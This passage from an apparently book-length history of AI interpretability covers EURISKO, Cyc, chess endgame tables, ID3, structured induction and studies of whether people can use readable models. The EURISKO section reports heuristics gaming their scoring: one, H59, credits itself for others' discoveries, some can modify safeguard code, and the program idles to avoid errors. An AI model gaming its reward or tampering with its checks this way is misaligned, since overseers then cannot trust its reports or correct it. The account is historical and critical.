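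There is evidence for the victories besides Lenat's own account. A Traveller magazine printed the 1981 fleet, and *EURISKO Lives*, a thread on a players' forum, also mentions his win and the change of rules. But Liu found that the printed list did not quite match Lenat's descriptions. Lenat wrote of a single ship that nobody could hit, while the list has at least three ships of every type. Liu found no record of what was in the 1982 fleet. Lenat is the only source for the nightly runs, the 60/40 split and the conversation with the last opponent. He is also the only source for a story about AM, in which the mathematician George Pólya recognised one of its results as something the young Ramanujan had once worked on.

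### The heuristic that claimed credit

One of the first heuristics EURISKO created, H59, soon reached a worth of 999, close to the maximum. Lenat examined it and could not at first understand why. He then monitored it and found that whenever the program made a promising conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers, so its worth rose because of work other heuristics had done.

This was hard to prevent, because the heuristics could change any of EURISKO's code, including any safeguard he added. He eventually moved a small part of the program out of their reach. He had to do something similar when EURISKO began to rate avoiding errors as highly as making discoveries. It could then meet its goal by doing nothing, and it did nothing for the rest of the night. EURISKO also produced a heuristic that classed all machine-made heuristics as terrible and called for their deletion, and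 this heuristic was one of the first to be deleted.

Lenat could read H59 and explain it after watching it, but he had not foreseen it. The fault was in his own scoring method, which rewarded any heuristic on the list without checking whether it had helped. Wiener had warned about this kind of gap between what people want and what they tell a machine to pursue. EURISKO's freedom made the gap harder to close than in Samuel's checkers program. Samuel could correct a sign or restore the old weights, and his program could not undo the correction.

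Lenat is also the only source for these stories. He presented them as faults in his program, which makes them more believable, though they make EURISKO look remarkably inventive.

### What the recovered code has shown

Lenat kept EURISKO's code to himself and in later decades said he had no copy of it or of AM. After he died in 2023, White_Flame reported in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* that both programs were in a public archive of files from Stanford's AI laboratory, found by searching for file names printed in Lenat's thesis. The archive had kept the files behind a password while Lenat was alive. Another programmer, seveno4, then published *EURISKO*, a version of the program that runs under a revived form of the old Lisp system. White_Flame reports that this took "almost no changes".

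EURISKO was therefore a real program that people can run, but this does not confirm what Lenat said it did in 1981. Repeating the tournament work would also require the changes he made each morning. The files may not include the version that won, because they come from his Stanford account and he ran the fleet designs on a Xerox machine.

Even with access, the code is hard to understand. White_Flame describes it as dense and often uncommented, and doubts that anyone will extend it without redesigning the whole program. But with AM's files, someone could now check how AM chose its next task, which Ritchie and Hanna had been unable to do.

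### Cyc and the knowledge nobody writes down

EURISKO stalled too, because its heuristics for creating heuristics stopped producing anything new after a dozen or so uses. Lenat thought people avoid this by drawing analogies from an enormous store of everyday knowledge. In 1984 he started Cyc at MCC, an American research consortium, to write that knowledge down. The group became a company, Cycorp, in 1995.

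Lenat didn't expect the work to produce a theory of intelligence. In a 1991 paper, he and Edward Feigenbaum mocked colleagues who hoped to find "Maxwell's equations of thought", and argued that almost all the power comes from the quantity of knowledge. Newell and Simon had wanted a program to serve as a theory, but if Lenat and Feigenbaum were right, the main general lesson about intelligence is that it takes a great many facts. They also wrote that a good experimental program must be able to behave in ways its designers don't expect, which seems at odds with the goal of controlling it.

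Lenat's staff planned to start by encoding encyclopedia articles, but then realised that Cyc most needed the knowledge the articles left out. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) gives the example of a horse led into a barn "while its head was still wet". Readers know that "its" refers to the horse, and that it would refer to the barn if the sentence said "roof" instead of "head". An ontologist, Cycorp's term for someone who wrote its assertions, would record this knowledge in the most general form that is usually true, such as "animals have heads".

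General statements saved Cyc's ontologists a lot of work. Cyc needed to include the fact that no moose is a mouse, and similar facts about nearly every other pair of species. Stating these separately for the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing would take something like 100 million assertions. The ontologists instead gave Cyc the standard biological classification and a single rule that two groups have no members in common unless one group is part of the other.

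Cyc's first language used records with slots, like EURISKO's. By the late 1980s the team had replaced it with CycL, a logical language that allows statements about other statements, such as "Ann hopes Bob doesn't know that she is late". Most assertions in CycL are true only by default. When arguments conflict, Cyc compares them and usually follows the more specific one. In Lenat and Marcus's example, Spaniards mostly speak Spanish at home, but most people in Vitoria speak Basque. Cyc therefore concludes that Fred, a Spaniard who lives in Vitoria, probably speaks Basque.

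Every assertion also belongs to a context. Jedi exist in the Star Wars context but not in the real-world one. A context can inherit assertions from more general ones, so the context for Canadian professional hockey includes Cyc's general assertions about hockey. With contexts, nobody has to make the whole knowledge base consistent, but ontologists have to choose a context for each assertion. A 2010 study that Liu quotes found that a trained ontologist could easily spend several minutes choosing the right one.

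### Is the parent smiling?

Lenat and Marcus show how Cyc reasons with the example of a person who sees their daughter take her first step. Is the person smiling? In everyday order, the derivation runs:

1. A daughter is one's child, and people love their children, so the person loves her.
2. People who see an event know who did what, so the person knows that she has taken her first step.
3. A first step is a significant accomplishment, and people are happy to learn that someone they love has accomplished something significant. The person is therefore happy.
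4. People smile when something makes them happy, so the person is smiling.

A program can find this by assuming that the person is not smiling and combining that assumption with the other statements until it reaches a contradiction. The steps are logically valid, but Lenat and Marcus call the result an argument rather than a proof, because six of the assertions it uses are only usually true.

Anyone can read the argument and challenge a step, just as a doctor could with MYCIN's rules. But the longer an argument is, the less reading it helps anyone judge whether the conclusion is true. If each of the six assertions held in 95 per cent of cases, independently of the others, all six would hold in about 74 per cent. Cyc often produced arguments a hundred steps long. If each step were 99 per cent reliable, all hundred would hold about 37 per cent of the time. These figures are only a rough guide,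 because real steps are not independent and the conclusion may be true even if a step fails. Still, a person could check a hundred such steps, find each one reasonable and reach a false conclusion.

### More than 1,100 reasoners

Cyc had millions of assertions, which raised Bar-Hillel's problem of finding the few relevant ones. Wolfram recalls in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* (2023) that Lenat at first saw the search for correct inferences as the main problem. A general theorem prover can in principle work with any assertion in CycL, but it is extremely slow with so many.

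Cycorp responded by keeping each assertion in CycL while also storing it in other forms, and by writing specialised reasoning modules for those forms. To work out whether Austin is in the Milky Way, for example, a theorem prover would have to follow a chain of dozens of statements about what is inside what. One Cyc module has already stored the results of all such chains, so it looks up the answer. Other modules solve quadratic equations or balance chemical equations. For each problem, Cyc uses the fastest module that can make progress, then passes what remains to all the modules again, repeating this until it has an answer or runs out of time.

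Cyc had 20 modules by 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023. The team often added one after finding that Cyc was too slow for a new customer. They showed its reasoning to human experts, asked how the experts avoided such a long route, and programmed the shortcut. This was a good use of a readable trace, because the experts could see where the time was going. But programming the shortcuts also moved knowledge out of individual assertions and into code, which fewer people could read.

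### What staff could foresee

Nobody could list in advance what Cyc would infer. Lenat and Marcus say that it could draw tens of billions of new conclusions in a single step of reasoning, and trillions of trillions in a few more. Ontologists checked each assertion by hand before adding it, and a tool warned them if the assertion seemed to contradict something already in Cyc. These checks caught some problems early, but others were found only when somebody asked Cyc a question that exposed them.

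In one early case that Liu quotes, Cyc apparently inferred that a melted bronze statue was still a statue. Somebody had entered the fact that bronze remains bronze whether it is solid or liquid, but nobody had thought to add that a statue must more or less keep its shape. The staff could explain the mistake as soon as they saw it and correct it by adding a fact, much as McCarthy had hoped, but they could hardly have predicted it by reading the assertions one by one.

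Some surprises were useful, or at least harmless. According to a 2003 news report, when Cyc was asked for a possible terrorist attack on the Hoover Dam, it produced a scenario with 1,000 trained dolphins carrying explosives. An analyst collecting ideas can ignore that suggestion, but a hospital or a bank might be much less tolerant of such surprises.

Predicting how long Cyc would take was harder still, and the best evidence is a footnote by Lenat in the 2023 paper. Cyc was supposed to call on its general theorem prover, which could in principle handle everything, when every other module had failed. The team eventually noticed that more than a million such calls in a row, over decades, had run out of time without an answer. About ten years before Lenat wrote the note, they "quietly turned the general theorem prover off", and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster.

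Users also had to consider that Cyc might fail to answer a question because it ran out of time rather than because it lacked the knowledge. A query had more than 150 adjustable settings, including the time allowed and the maximum number of steps. In 2007 Cyc's own staff experimented with these settings and found six combinations that worked for almost all the queries they tested.

### Lenat's forecasts

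Lenat often spoke of "priming the knowledge pump". People would enter facts by hand until Cyc knew enough to understand ordinary text, after which it would learn mainly by reading and later by doing experiments. Liu collected his forecasts and the figures Cycorp published:

| Date | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 | By about 2000, nobody would consider having a computer without Cyc | Cycorp worked for a limited number of companies and government agencies |
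| 1990 | Cyc would be ready to learn mainly by reading by 1995 | In 1995 Lenat expected this within the next ten years |
| 2001 | Cyc would have 100 million assertions by 2007 | It had about 15 million in 2015 and eventually about 30 million |
| 2001 | By 2011 Cyc would know everything humanity knew, and would go on to do its own experiments | In 2023 people still checked every assertion by hand |

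Liu estimates that Cyc cost about 200 million dollars and took 2,000 person-years. That is around 15,000 assertions per person-year, although ontologists did only part of the work.

In 2016 Lenat spoke of Cyc's "doneness" in MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work*. He said most of what remained to be added was in specialist fields such as finance or medicine. A new company, Lucid, was selling the system and hoped Cyc would find patients for clinical studies and give a clear chain of reasoning for each choice.

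Cyc never began to learn by reading, because it never became good enough at translating English into CycL. Liu found only four examples of such translations, all simple sentences, in everything Cycorp had published. In a 2006 test, one method's results were correct about half the time. By 2023 Lenat hoped that large language models, neural networks trained on huge amounts of text, might do the translating. He and Marcus reported that GPT-3's translation of a sentence about touching a blue object in Paris looked nearly right at first, but wrongly gave the date as the thing doing the touching.

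### A failed project with readable answers?

Liu concludes that Cyc failed to reach "intellectual maturity", may never reach it, and shows no evidence of general intelligence. The missed forecasts support this well, because Lenat made them himself and many had dates and numbers. Liu also found that every known commercial use relied on standard methods that other companies offered. The essay is openly polemical towards the end, and Cycorp's secrecy limits what anyone can prove. But a company with a program that could read and learn from ordinary books would have had good reason to show it.

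Lenat and Marcus made a different case for Cyc. They wanted AI whose answers people could check, which did not require Cyc to be as intelligent as a person. They described a doctor who asked ChatGPT for the source of an unexpected answer and received a convincing reference to an article that did not exist. They wrote that Cyc provides every step of its reasoning and the origin of every fact and rule. They proposed combining Cyc with language models, rather than replacing them, so that each could check the other.

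Lenat and Marcus's best example is a project with the Cleveland Clinic. Researchers had statistical links between patients' mutations and diseases, many of them spurious. Cyc looked for a causal chain that might explain a link, such as a mutation that affects a gene, which affects a protein, and so on through ten or more steps to weak bones. The chain could also imply something else about the patient, such as slightly raised vitamin D, which the researchers could check in their database. They could therefore use the readable argument to test the conclusion independently, which is much more useful than being able to follow the steps. Lenat and Marcus do not say how many of the chains passed such tests.

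Former employees described the system in anonymous online comments, which Liu quotes but calls unverified rumours. They praised the company's intellectual culture and said it had solved real technical problems. But one described spending whole days looking through different versions of the same systems, written 20 years apart, with no indication of which still worked. Another wrote that much of what Cyc produced for customers came from algorithms that programmers had written by hand, sometimes the night before a demonstration. According to this person, Lenat thought Cyc had worked out such answers from general principles, and nobody corrected him. The same person wrote that in many projects it was "hard to point your finger at exactly where the 'AI' is happening".

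A few anonymous comments cannot show how common this was, but they fit Lenat's own account of how the modules grew in number. They also suggest that Cyc could not always explain its answers as completely as promised. Cyc can still list the facts behind an answer when a module looks up that Austin is in the Milky Way. But if a programmer wrote a module to produce the answer a customer expected, someone who doubts the result has to read the code, even if the trace names the module. The comment about Lenat is more troubling because, if it is accurate, he misunderstood how his own system reached its answers while arguing that anyone could audit them.

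Marcus had been sceptical of Cyc. In a 2015 review, he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis wrote that it was very difficult for an outsider to tell what the project had accomplished, and that nobody had published a systematic evaluation. The 2023 paper describes Cyc's methods in more detail but does not include a systematic evaluation either. Few of the researchers who might have wanted to audit Cyc's reasoning were able to. Cycorp released part of the knowledge base as OpenCyc in 2001 and withdrew it in 2017. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) takes up Lenat and Marcus's requirements for trustworthy AI, but describes Cyc's reception outside the company as "lukewarm" and suggests that its closed design may be one reason.

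## Chess endgames and tests of whether people can follow exact rules

Lenat and Marcus expected people to check Cyc's conclusions by reading its arguments, but they did not report how well readers could do this. Chess endgames, in which only a few pieces remain on the board, allow a better test. A computer can establish the right answer for every possible position, so researchers can rule out errors in a program as the reason an expert cannot follow it. Donald Michie and his colleagues at Edinburgh used endgames for this purpose from the late 1970s. Later researchers used his ideas to design controlled experiments on whether correct rules help the people who read them.

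### Four million positions, worked out backwards

With king and queen against king and rook, the queen's side can force a win from nearly every position. Ken Thompson of Bell Telephone Laboratories built a table of the best move in each position. Four pieces can stand on 64 squares in about 15 million ways, and either side may be about to move, which makes about 30 million positions. Without pawns, rotating or reflecting the board doesn't affect the play, so the table needs only one-eighth as many entries, or roughly four million.

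A program can fill in such a table by starting from the end of the game:

1. Mark every position in which the queen's side has already won, such as a checkmate.
2. Find the positions from which the queen's side can reach one of these in a single move. Mark them as won, and store that move.
3. Find the positions in which every move by the rook's side leads to a position marked as won. Mark them as lost for the rook, and store the move that delays defeat longest.
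4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, going one move further back each time, until a pass adds nothing new.

The method is short enough to learn in a few minutes, and it contains no strategy. The table it produces is perfect if the program has no bugs, but nobody can check the table by reading its four million entries. Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988), in *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement*, wrote that the only known check was to build a second table from scratch and compare the two. When they tried this for a larger endgame, moving their software to a different computer exposed discrepancies that took five months to resolve.

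### Masters against the table

Thompson took his program to a conference in Toronto in 1977. There he invited two International Masters, former world correspondence champion Hans Berliner and Canadian champion Lawrence Day, to show how to win with the queen (Michie and Johnston, *The Creative Computer*, 1984). They tried many times and failed, although every position they faced was winning.

Chess players learn never to separate the king and rook in this endgame, because the rook needs the king's protection. The program separated them whenever the table contained a narrow line of play that postponed defeat. When Berliner and Day asked what its strategy was, Thompson could tell them only that the moves were in the table.

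Walter Browne, a grandmaster and US champion, did better in 1978. According to *Browne v Belle*, a post by DavidMMIX on a chess website, Browne conceded the first of two games as a draw after 45 moves, because he could not win within the 50 moves the rules allowed, and won the second. ChessBase's *How God plays chess* also describes top players saying that the win was easy and then failing repeatedly, though it dates the table to the early 1980s. Michie described the Toronto games in a report of October 1977, so the earlier date is more reliable.

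The masters had learned rules of thumb that worked against human opponents, who had learned the same rules. Browne's second game shows that a person can beat a perfect defence. But the table helped him only as a difficult opponent, since it contained no ideas he could study.

Michie and Jean Hayes-Michie later used databases that Thompson supplied to look for endgames that might be beyond people altogether. A. J. Roycroft, whom they call the world's foremost endgame scholar, studied two bishops against a knight and partly mastered it. Michie and Hayes-Michie also sent thirteen grandmasters one of the longest solutions in the database for queen against two bishops, an endgame with about a hundred million positions, and asked them to divide it into phases. Three replied, and all asked that their comments not be used publicly. Michie and Hayes-Michie thought the complexity had awed the others,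 but those grandmasters may have had other reasons for not replying.

### How ID3 learns a tree from examples

Michie hoped to compress these enormous tables into rules that people could read. In 1978, while teaching at Stanford, he set his class a problem from the endgame of king and rook against king and knight. Ross Quinlan, a visiting professor from Sydney, solved it with a program he developed into ID3.

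ID3 produces a decision tree, a series of questions in which each answer leads either to another question or to a verdict. It starts with a list of questions that a person has supplied and a set of examples labeled with the correct verdict. At each point it chooses the question that leaves the least uncertainty about the verdict.

Suppose there are eight positions with the knight's side to move, four of them lost and four safe. If a fraction *p* of the positions are lost and a fraction *q* are safe, the uncertainty in bits is −*p* log₂ *p* − *q* log₂ *q*. It is 1 bit for an even split and 0 when all the verdicts are the same. In this invented example, ID3 has two questions to choose from:

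| Question | If yes | If no | Average uncertainty left | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the knight next to its own king? | 1 lost, 3 safe | 3 lost, 1 safe | 0.81 bits | 0.19 bits |
| Is the rook attacking both the king and the knight? | 3 lost, 0 safe | 1 lost, 4 safe | 0.45 bits | 0.55 bits |

For the second question, the "yes" group has no uncertainty. The "no" group has 0.72 bits and contains five of the eight positions, so the average uncertainty is 5/8 × 0.72 = 0.45 bits. The information gain is the original 1 bit minus this average, or 0.55 bits. ID3 therefore tests for the double attack first. The "yes" group needs no more questions, and ID3 repeats the procedure on the five positions in the "no" group.

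When there are too many examples to process at once, ID3 builds a tree from a small sample and tests it on the rest. It then adds some of the misclassified cases to the sample, discards the whole tree and builds a new one. A hard problem could take about twenty rounds. Michie noted that discarding the whole tree shocked many people, because humans prefer to patch their theories.

### Exact trees that experts could not read

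Michie had given the class the problem of deciding whether the knight's side was lost in two ply, where a ply is one move by one player. This means that whatever move the knight's side makes, the rook's side can capture the knight or give checkmate on its next move. A master sees this almost at a glance. Quinlan went on to the three-ply case, in which the rook's side moves first. Masters may need half a minute for such a position, and occasionally get it wrong.

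Quinlan worked out 49 features to describe each position. ID3 then produced a tree with 177 nodes from 715 training examples in 34 seconds. The tree was exact and ran five times faster than the best program Quinlan could write himself, which had taken him months. Michie acknowledged that choosing the features had taken much human work, but the result still looked like a breakthrough in the cost of producing software.

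Then they showed the tree to a chess master. The master could make no sense of it, according to Michie, who called the result "a total blackout". His group got the same result with other endgames, as did industrial partners with trees for locating faults in circuit boards and for controlling processes. These are reports of what experts said, without scores or a comparison group, but they come from several fields.

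Quinlan's tree was probably hard to understand because of how ID3 chooses its questions. ID3 picks the question with the best numerical score for separating the remaining examples, whether or not it has anything to do with the question before. A chess player who asks whether the knight can escape and then whether its king blocks the way has a reason for asking the second question. The tree's size is a weaker explanation, because XCON was far larger and engineers could still work with it. A person could also apply the tree by hand, by answering the questions along one path.

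But people can understand some learned rules. Ryszard Michalski's group at the University of Illinois used a different learning program on 307 cases of diseased soya bean plants. The resulting rules misdiagnosed one of 376 new plants, while the rules that the plant pathologist Barry Jacobsen had written with a programmer's help were right in 83 per cent of cases. Jacobsen improved his rules until they were right in 93 per cent, then gave up and adopted the program's rules as his own reference material. Because he could read them, he learned something about his subject from rules that nobody had written by hand.

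Michie was willing to accept opaque programs for some purposes, but not for nuclear power stations or the American missile warning system. A two-year study for the European Economic Community had already persuaded him that much hand-written control software was too opaque to be safe. Cheap, automatically generated programs would add to the amount of opaque software.

### The human window

Michie (1982), in *Experiments on the Mechanization of Game-learning*, used the term "human window" for the programs that a person can both understand and carry out mentally. He imagined a spectrum of complete, correct programs for the same task that differ in how much they calculate and how much they store.

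A program at one extreme stores only the rules of chess and works out everything else by search. People can easily check such a program, but they cannot follow it as it runs. If the player with the queen has 20 moves to choose from and the player with the rook has 15, looking three moves ahead for each side means considering 300 × 300 × 300, or 27 million, sequences.

*From Chinese Room to Human Window*, by van Emden and Vellino, points out that Thompson's endgame table could be printed like a telephone directory, and anyone could look up the right move. At 400 entries a page, it would fill 10,000 pages. One estimate puts a grandmaster's store of chess patterns at about 50,000, so the table has some 80 times as many entries. A reader who memorised it would still not know what any of the moves were for.

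Between these extremes, a programmer can divide the game into stages, such as driving the enemy king to the edge of the board, and search only within each stage. If there are ten possibilities at every step, a single search nine steps deep has to cover a billion sequences, while three searches of three steps each cover 3,000 in total. A person still can't search thousands of sequences, but the stages correspond to aims that a chess player recognises, and further division or a few stored patterns can make the searches smaller still.

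Quinlan's tree fits this account poorly. It uses little memory and calculation, so it should fall within the window, yet the master could not understand it. Michie and Johnston partly addressed this by adding that a program must hold its information in concepts that people already have. That is a separate requirement, which can't be checked by measuring bytes and processing steps.

They also argued that designers would have to sacrifice performance to gain transparency, and that this was worthwhile because computers were getting cheaper while human labor was not. Van Emden and Vellino were more optimistic. They argued that if both memory and processing cost money, the cheapest program for an endgame is likely to lie somewhere in the middle of the spectrum, where the useful concepts are. But they conceded that even the cheapest computer on sale could now hold Thompson's whole table. Cost is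 therefore no longer a reason to prefer the intelligible program for queen against rook.

Michie's favourite example of what could go wrong was a Dutch steel mill. In 1975 Hoogovens installed a computer-controlled mill for rolling hot steel into strips, and kept human operators to supervise it. The operators could not understand what the computer was doing, so they learned to stand back, and intervened too late when something did go wrong. Output fell below that of plants with older controls. Opaque control programs were only part of the problem, because the new design also enclosed the steel, so the operators could not see what they were working on.

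### Shapiro's structured induction

Alen Shapiro, who worked on Michie's project at Edinburgh, looked for a way to keep ID3's accuracy and make its trees readable. His method, which Shapiro (1983), in *The Role of Structured Induction in Expert Systems*, calls structured induction, has people divide the problem before the program learns anything:

1. A chess expert breaks the problem into subproblems, and breaks those up too if they are still complicated.
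2. For each of the smallest subproblems, the expert supplies example positions, and ID3 produces a small tree.
3. The expert reads the tree, and adds more examples if it is wrong or makes no sense.
4. The answer to the subproblem then becomes a single question in the tree one level up.

Shapiro first tried this on king and pawn against king, with the side without the pawn to move. This endgame is small. Each king has 64 possible squares and the pawn has 24, counting mirror-image positions once, so a complete table that other researchers published in 1977 had 98,304 entries. Shapiro divided the endgame into five subproblems. One was whether the pawn can reach the far end of the board before the enemy king catches it. Another dealt with pawns on the edge of the board, which are harder to promote.

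Shapiro's second endgame was difficult even for players of international master standard. White has a king and a pawn one square from becoming a queen, and Black has a king and a rook. White is to move, and the program must determine whether White wins. Shapiro's solution had nine trees in four levels. The top tree tests, among other things, whether Black can delay the new queen, and the trees below it test for particular kinds of delay. For example, Black may be threatening checkmate or attacking two things at once, or White's king may be standing on the square the pawn needs.

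The finished rule was correct for every position. Shapiro also had ID3 produce 50 trees for the same endgame without dividing it into subproblems, and these were also 100 per cent correct, so accuracy cannot account for any difference in how readable the rules were. The structured version could also print a comment on a position, made from the questions and answers that led to its verdict.

Shapiro concluded that people could understand the structured rules, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the rules were accurate. The experts had chosen the subproblems themselves, so they were bound to find the divisions natural. A player who had never seen them would be a harder test. Much of the rules' readability also came from people, because the experts chose the subproblems and ID3 found the rules within each one. GPS similarly needed a person to give it its ranking of differences.

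The method also worked outside chess. Michie describes WILLARD, a program of 30 small trees for forecasting severe thunderstorms. Its developers used only about 140 examples out of nine million possible situations. WILLARD compared favourably with the official American forecasts in several test cases and could explain its reasoning in full.

### Rules that teach their readers

In 1988 Michie proposed three standards for programs that learn. A weak learner gets better at its task with more data. A strong learner also states what it has learned in explicit symbols, as ID3 does. An ultra-strong learner can teach people what it has learned, so that they do better than they would by studying the same data alone.

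Quinlan's tree meets Michie's strong standard but, judging by the chess master's reaction, fails the ultra-strong one. The ultra-strong standard requires checking whether people can follow the rules, whereas the founders of symbolic AI had tended to treat explicit symbols as enough.

Stephen Muggleton, who had worked with Michie in Edinburgh, published the first such check with four colleagues in 2018. *Survey of explainable machine learning with visual and granular methods beyond quasi-explanations* (2020) summarises their definition of a program's comprehensibility as the average accuracy with which people can apply the program to new cases after studying it briefly and then putting it away. Inspection time is how long they spend studying it. Textual complexity is the number of symbols in the program. The rule "X is a grandparent of Y if X is a parent of Z and Z is a parent of Y" mentions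 a relation three times and a variable six times, so its textual complexity is 9.

Their programs came from inductive logic programming, a method that learns logical rules from examples and background facts. It can also invent concepts that nobody gave it, much as Shapiro's experts had named subproblems. In one set of trials, Muggleton and his colleagues found that comprehension depended both on how complex the rules were and on whether they contained invented concepts with meaningless labels. Drew McDermott had recommended such labels as a cure for wishful thinking by programmers. They may help with that, but they make the rules harder for readers to understand.

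In the other set of trials, participants saw examples of a relation between objects and tried to work out what it was. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) reports that they could not do so reliably, but could apply the learning system's definition to new cases once they were given it. A readable program can therefore teach people some ideas that they have trouble discovering themselves. The definition was short, so the result doesn't show that people could learn from a long one.

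### When correct rules make people worse

In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) tested whether a learned program could also do harm. They used a simple two-player game with the same structure as noughts and crosses, because a learning system can find a correct strategy for it and people can improve with practice. Some participants learned only by playing, while others also received explanations drawn from the machine's learned strategy.

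The researchers predicted the results from what they call a cognitive window, a development of Michie's idea with two limits:

- **Learning the rules.** The rules must come from a small enough range of possible programs. A rule with more relations and more conditions has more alternatives that a reader could confuse it with.
- **Using the rules.** Following them in one's head must take less effort than solving the problem by a more basic method, such as trying out the moves.

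Participants did significantly better than people who had learned alone when the explanation fell within both limits, and significantly worse when it fell outside them. The rules were explicit and correct in both cases, so being explicit and correct was not enough to make them useful.

This is stronger evidence than the chess master's blackout because it compares groups and measures what people did rather than what they said. However, it covers only beginners playing a very small game. An expert with months to study a set of rules may get past the stage at which the rules do harm.

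*Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) compares how people reuse concepts they have learned with how a logic program builds new definitions from old ones. In its trials, people understood more when they met simple concepts before complex ones. Shapiro had arranged his trees in the same way, building each level from the answers to the one below.

### Lipton, Rudin and the length of the list

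By the mid-2010s, neural networks outperformed most hand-written and symbolic systems, but many researchers recommended rules or decision trees wherever people needed to understand a decision. Zachary Lipton objected in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) that no type of model is interpretable in itself. He asked whether a person could work through every calculation from the inputs in a reasonable time. A very long list of rules or a very deep tree fails this test, and a small enough neural network passes it. For example, the neural unit with three weights in the lamp examples at the start is much easier to follow than XCON.

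Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, defended interpretable models in her 2019 article "Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead." She objected to the common practice of explaining an opaque model with a second, simpler one. If the simpler model matched the original perfectly, nobody would need the original. Otherwise the explanation is sometimes wrong, and a judge or a doctor can't tell when.

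Rudin's main example was predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. American courts used COMPAS, a commercial program whose formula is secret. Her group found a list of three short rules, based on age, sex and number of previous offences, that was about as accurate. She argued that simple models should often do as well when the data consist of meaningful measurements, because if many different models fit the data about equally well, there is a good chance that at least one of them is simple.

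Lipton and Rudin can both be right, since he was discussing long lists of rules and she was recommending short ones. They differ over how often a short model will be good enough. Arrests are hard for any model to predict, so a complicated model can do little better than three rules. In chess endgames, by contrast, every position has an exact answer, and three rules would get many of them wrong. Shapiro needed nine trees for a board with four pieces. His work also complicates Lipton's test, because people could apply the undivided trees step by step too, without understanding them.

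### Spotting a model's mistakes

Rudin also expected interpretable models to make errors easier to find. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), with 3,800 participants over several experiments. Participants saw details of New York apartments and a model's estimate of each apartment's price. The model was a weighted sum, like Samuel's scoring formula for checkers. It used either two features or eight, and only some participants could see the weights. Every version gave the same estimates.

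People who could see the workings of a model with two features were the best at predicting its estimates, but they did not follow those estimates any more closely than the others did. When the model made a large mistake, people who could see the weights were less likely to notice and correct it. For example, the model's price for an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms was much too high. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and her colleagues thought the extra information had distracted people from how unusual the apartment was.

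This result separates understanding from control, which the founders of symbolic AI had expected to go together. Seeing the weights improved people's understanding of the model, in that they could predict it better, but made them worse at catching its errors, which is part of controlling it. The participants were members of the public who spent a few minutes on the task, so a property valuer might do better. But anyone who claims that a visible model is safer now has to test that claim on the people who will use the model.

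### Explanations written by language models

Researchers had usually written the explanations for these experiments by hand or with fixed templates. Large language models can now translate a learned program into ordinary English, which could make Michie's ultra-strong standard much easier to meet. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) reports a first attempt to use such explanations to teach people a strategy for active learning, that is, for choosing which examples to ask about next. The explanations were not yet sufficient. Plain English spares readers from learning unfamiliar notation, but they must still remember the strategy and carry it out.

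*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* nevertheless proposes the ultra-strong standard as a central aim for AI systems that make scientific discoveries. It argues that researchers should judge an explanation by whether people can use it correctly, and that different scientists may need different explanations. This agrees with Rosenberg's view that comprehension depends on who is trying to understand a system and why. These differences also make the standard more work to apply, because an explanation that has helped one group may need another trial before anyone relies on it with another.

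## Neural networks, readable in full and hard to follow

Language models are neural networks, which the founders of symbolic AI had set aside in favour of rules. Anyone with a copy of a trained network can read every weight and repeat every step of the arithmetic, so in principle the network is as transparent as XCON was. Yet the people who build large networks often can't explain the answers those networks give. Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, wrote in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* that the strategies a model learns in training "arrive inscrutable to us".

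People can turn a common kind of neural network into if-then rules without changing any of its answers. The rules are usually no easier to follow than the weights, so the difficulty isn't just the notation, though a list of weights looks much less readable than one of rules.

### Seven rules for three units

Many networks consist of rectified linear units. Such a unit computes a weighted sum, as the lamp unit did, and adds a constant. It passes on the total if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Each unit is therefore either off or follows a simple formula, as *On the number of response regions of deep feed forward networks* (2013) explains.

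Suppose a bank uses an invented network to score loan applicants by their income *x* and savings *y*, both in tens of thousands of dollars. It has three units:

- Unit A passes on *x* − 2 if this is positive, and otherwise 0.
- Unit B passes on *y* − 1 if this is positive, and otherwise 0.
- Unit C passes on *x* + *y* − 5 if this is positive, and otherwise 0.

The score is 2A + B − 3C. If A and B are on and C is off, this becomes 2(*x* − 2) + (*y* − 1), or 2*x* + *y* − 5. Working through the other combinations in the same way gives seven rules:

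| Units that are on | If | Then the score is |
|---|---|---|
| None | *x* ≤ 2 and *y* ≤ 1 | 0 |
| A | *x* > 2, *y* ≤ 1 and *x* + *y* ≤ 5 | 2*x* − 4 |
| B | *x* ≤ 2, *y* > 1 and *x* + *y* ≤ 5 | *y* − 1 |
| A and B | *x* > 2, *y* > 1 and *x* + *y* ≤ 5 | 2*x* + *y* − 5 |
| A and C | *x* > 2, *y* ≤ 1 and *x* + *y* > 5 | 11 − *x* − 3*y* |
| B and C | *x* ≤ 2, *y* > 1 and *x* + *y* > 5 | 14 − 3*x* − 2*y* |
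| All three | *x* > 2, *y* > 1 and *x* + *y* > 5 | 10 − *x* − 2*y* |

There is no eighth rule, because C can't be on by itself. If *x* is at most 2 and *y* is at most 1, their sum can't exceed 5.

On a graph of income against savings, each unit switches on at a straight line, and each rule covers one of the regions between the lines. The first line divides the graph into two regions. A second line that crosses it makes four. A third line that crosses the first two splits three of those four regions, which makes seven.

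One layer of *n* units with *d* inputs can produce at most C(*n*, 0) + C(*n*, 1) + … + C(*n*, *d*) regions, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. For three units and two inputs, the maximum is 1 + 3 + 3 = 7. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) confirms that a network can reach this maximum.

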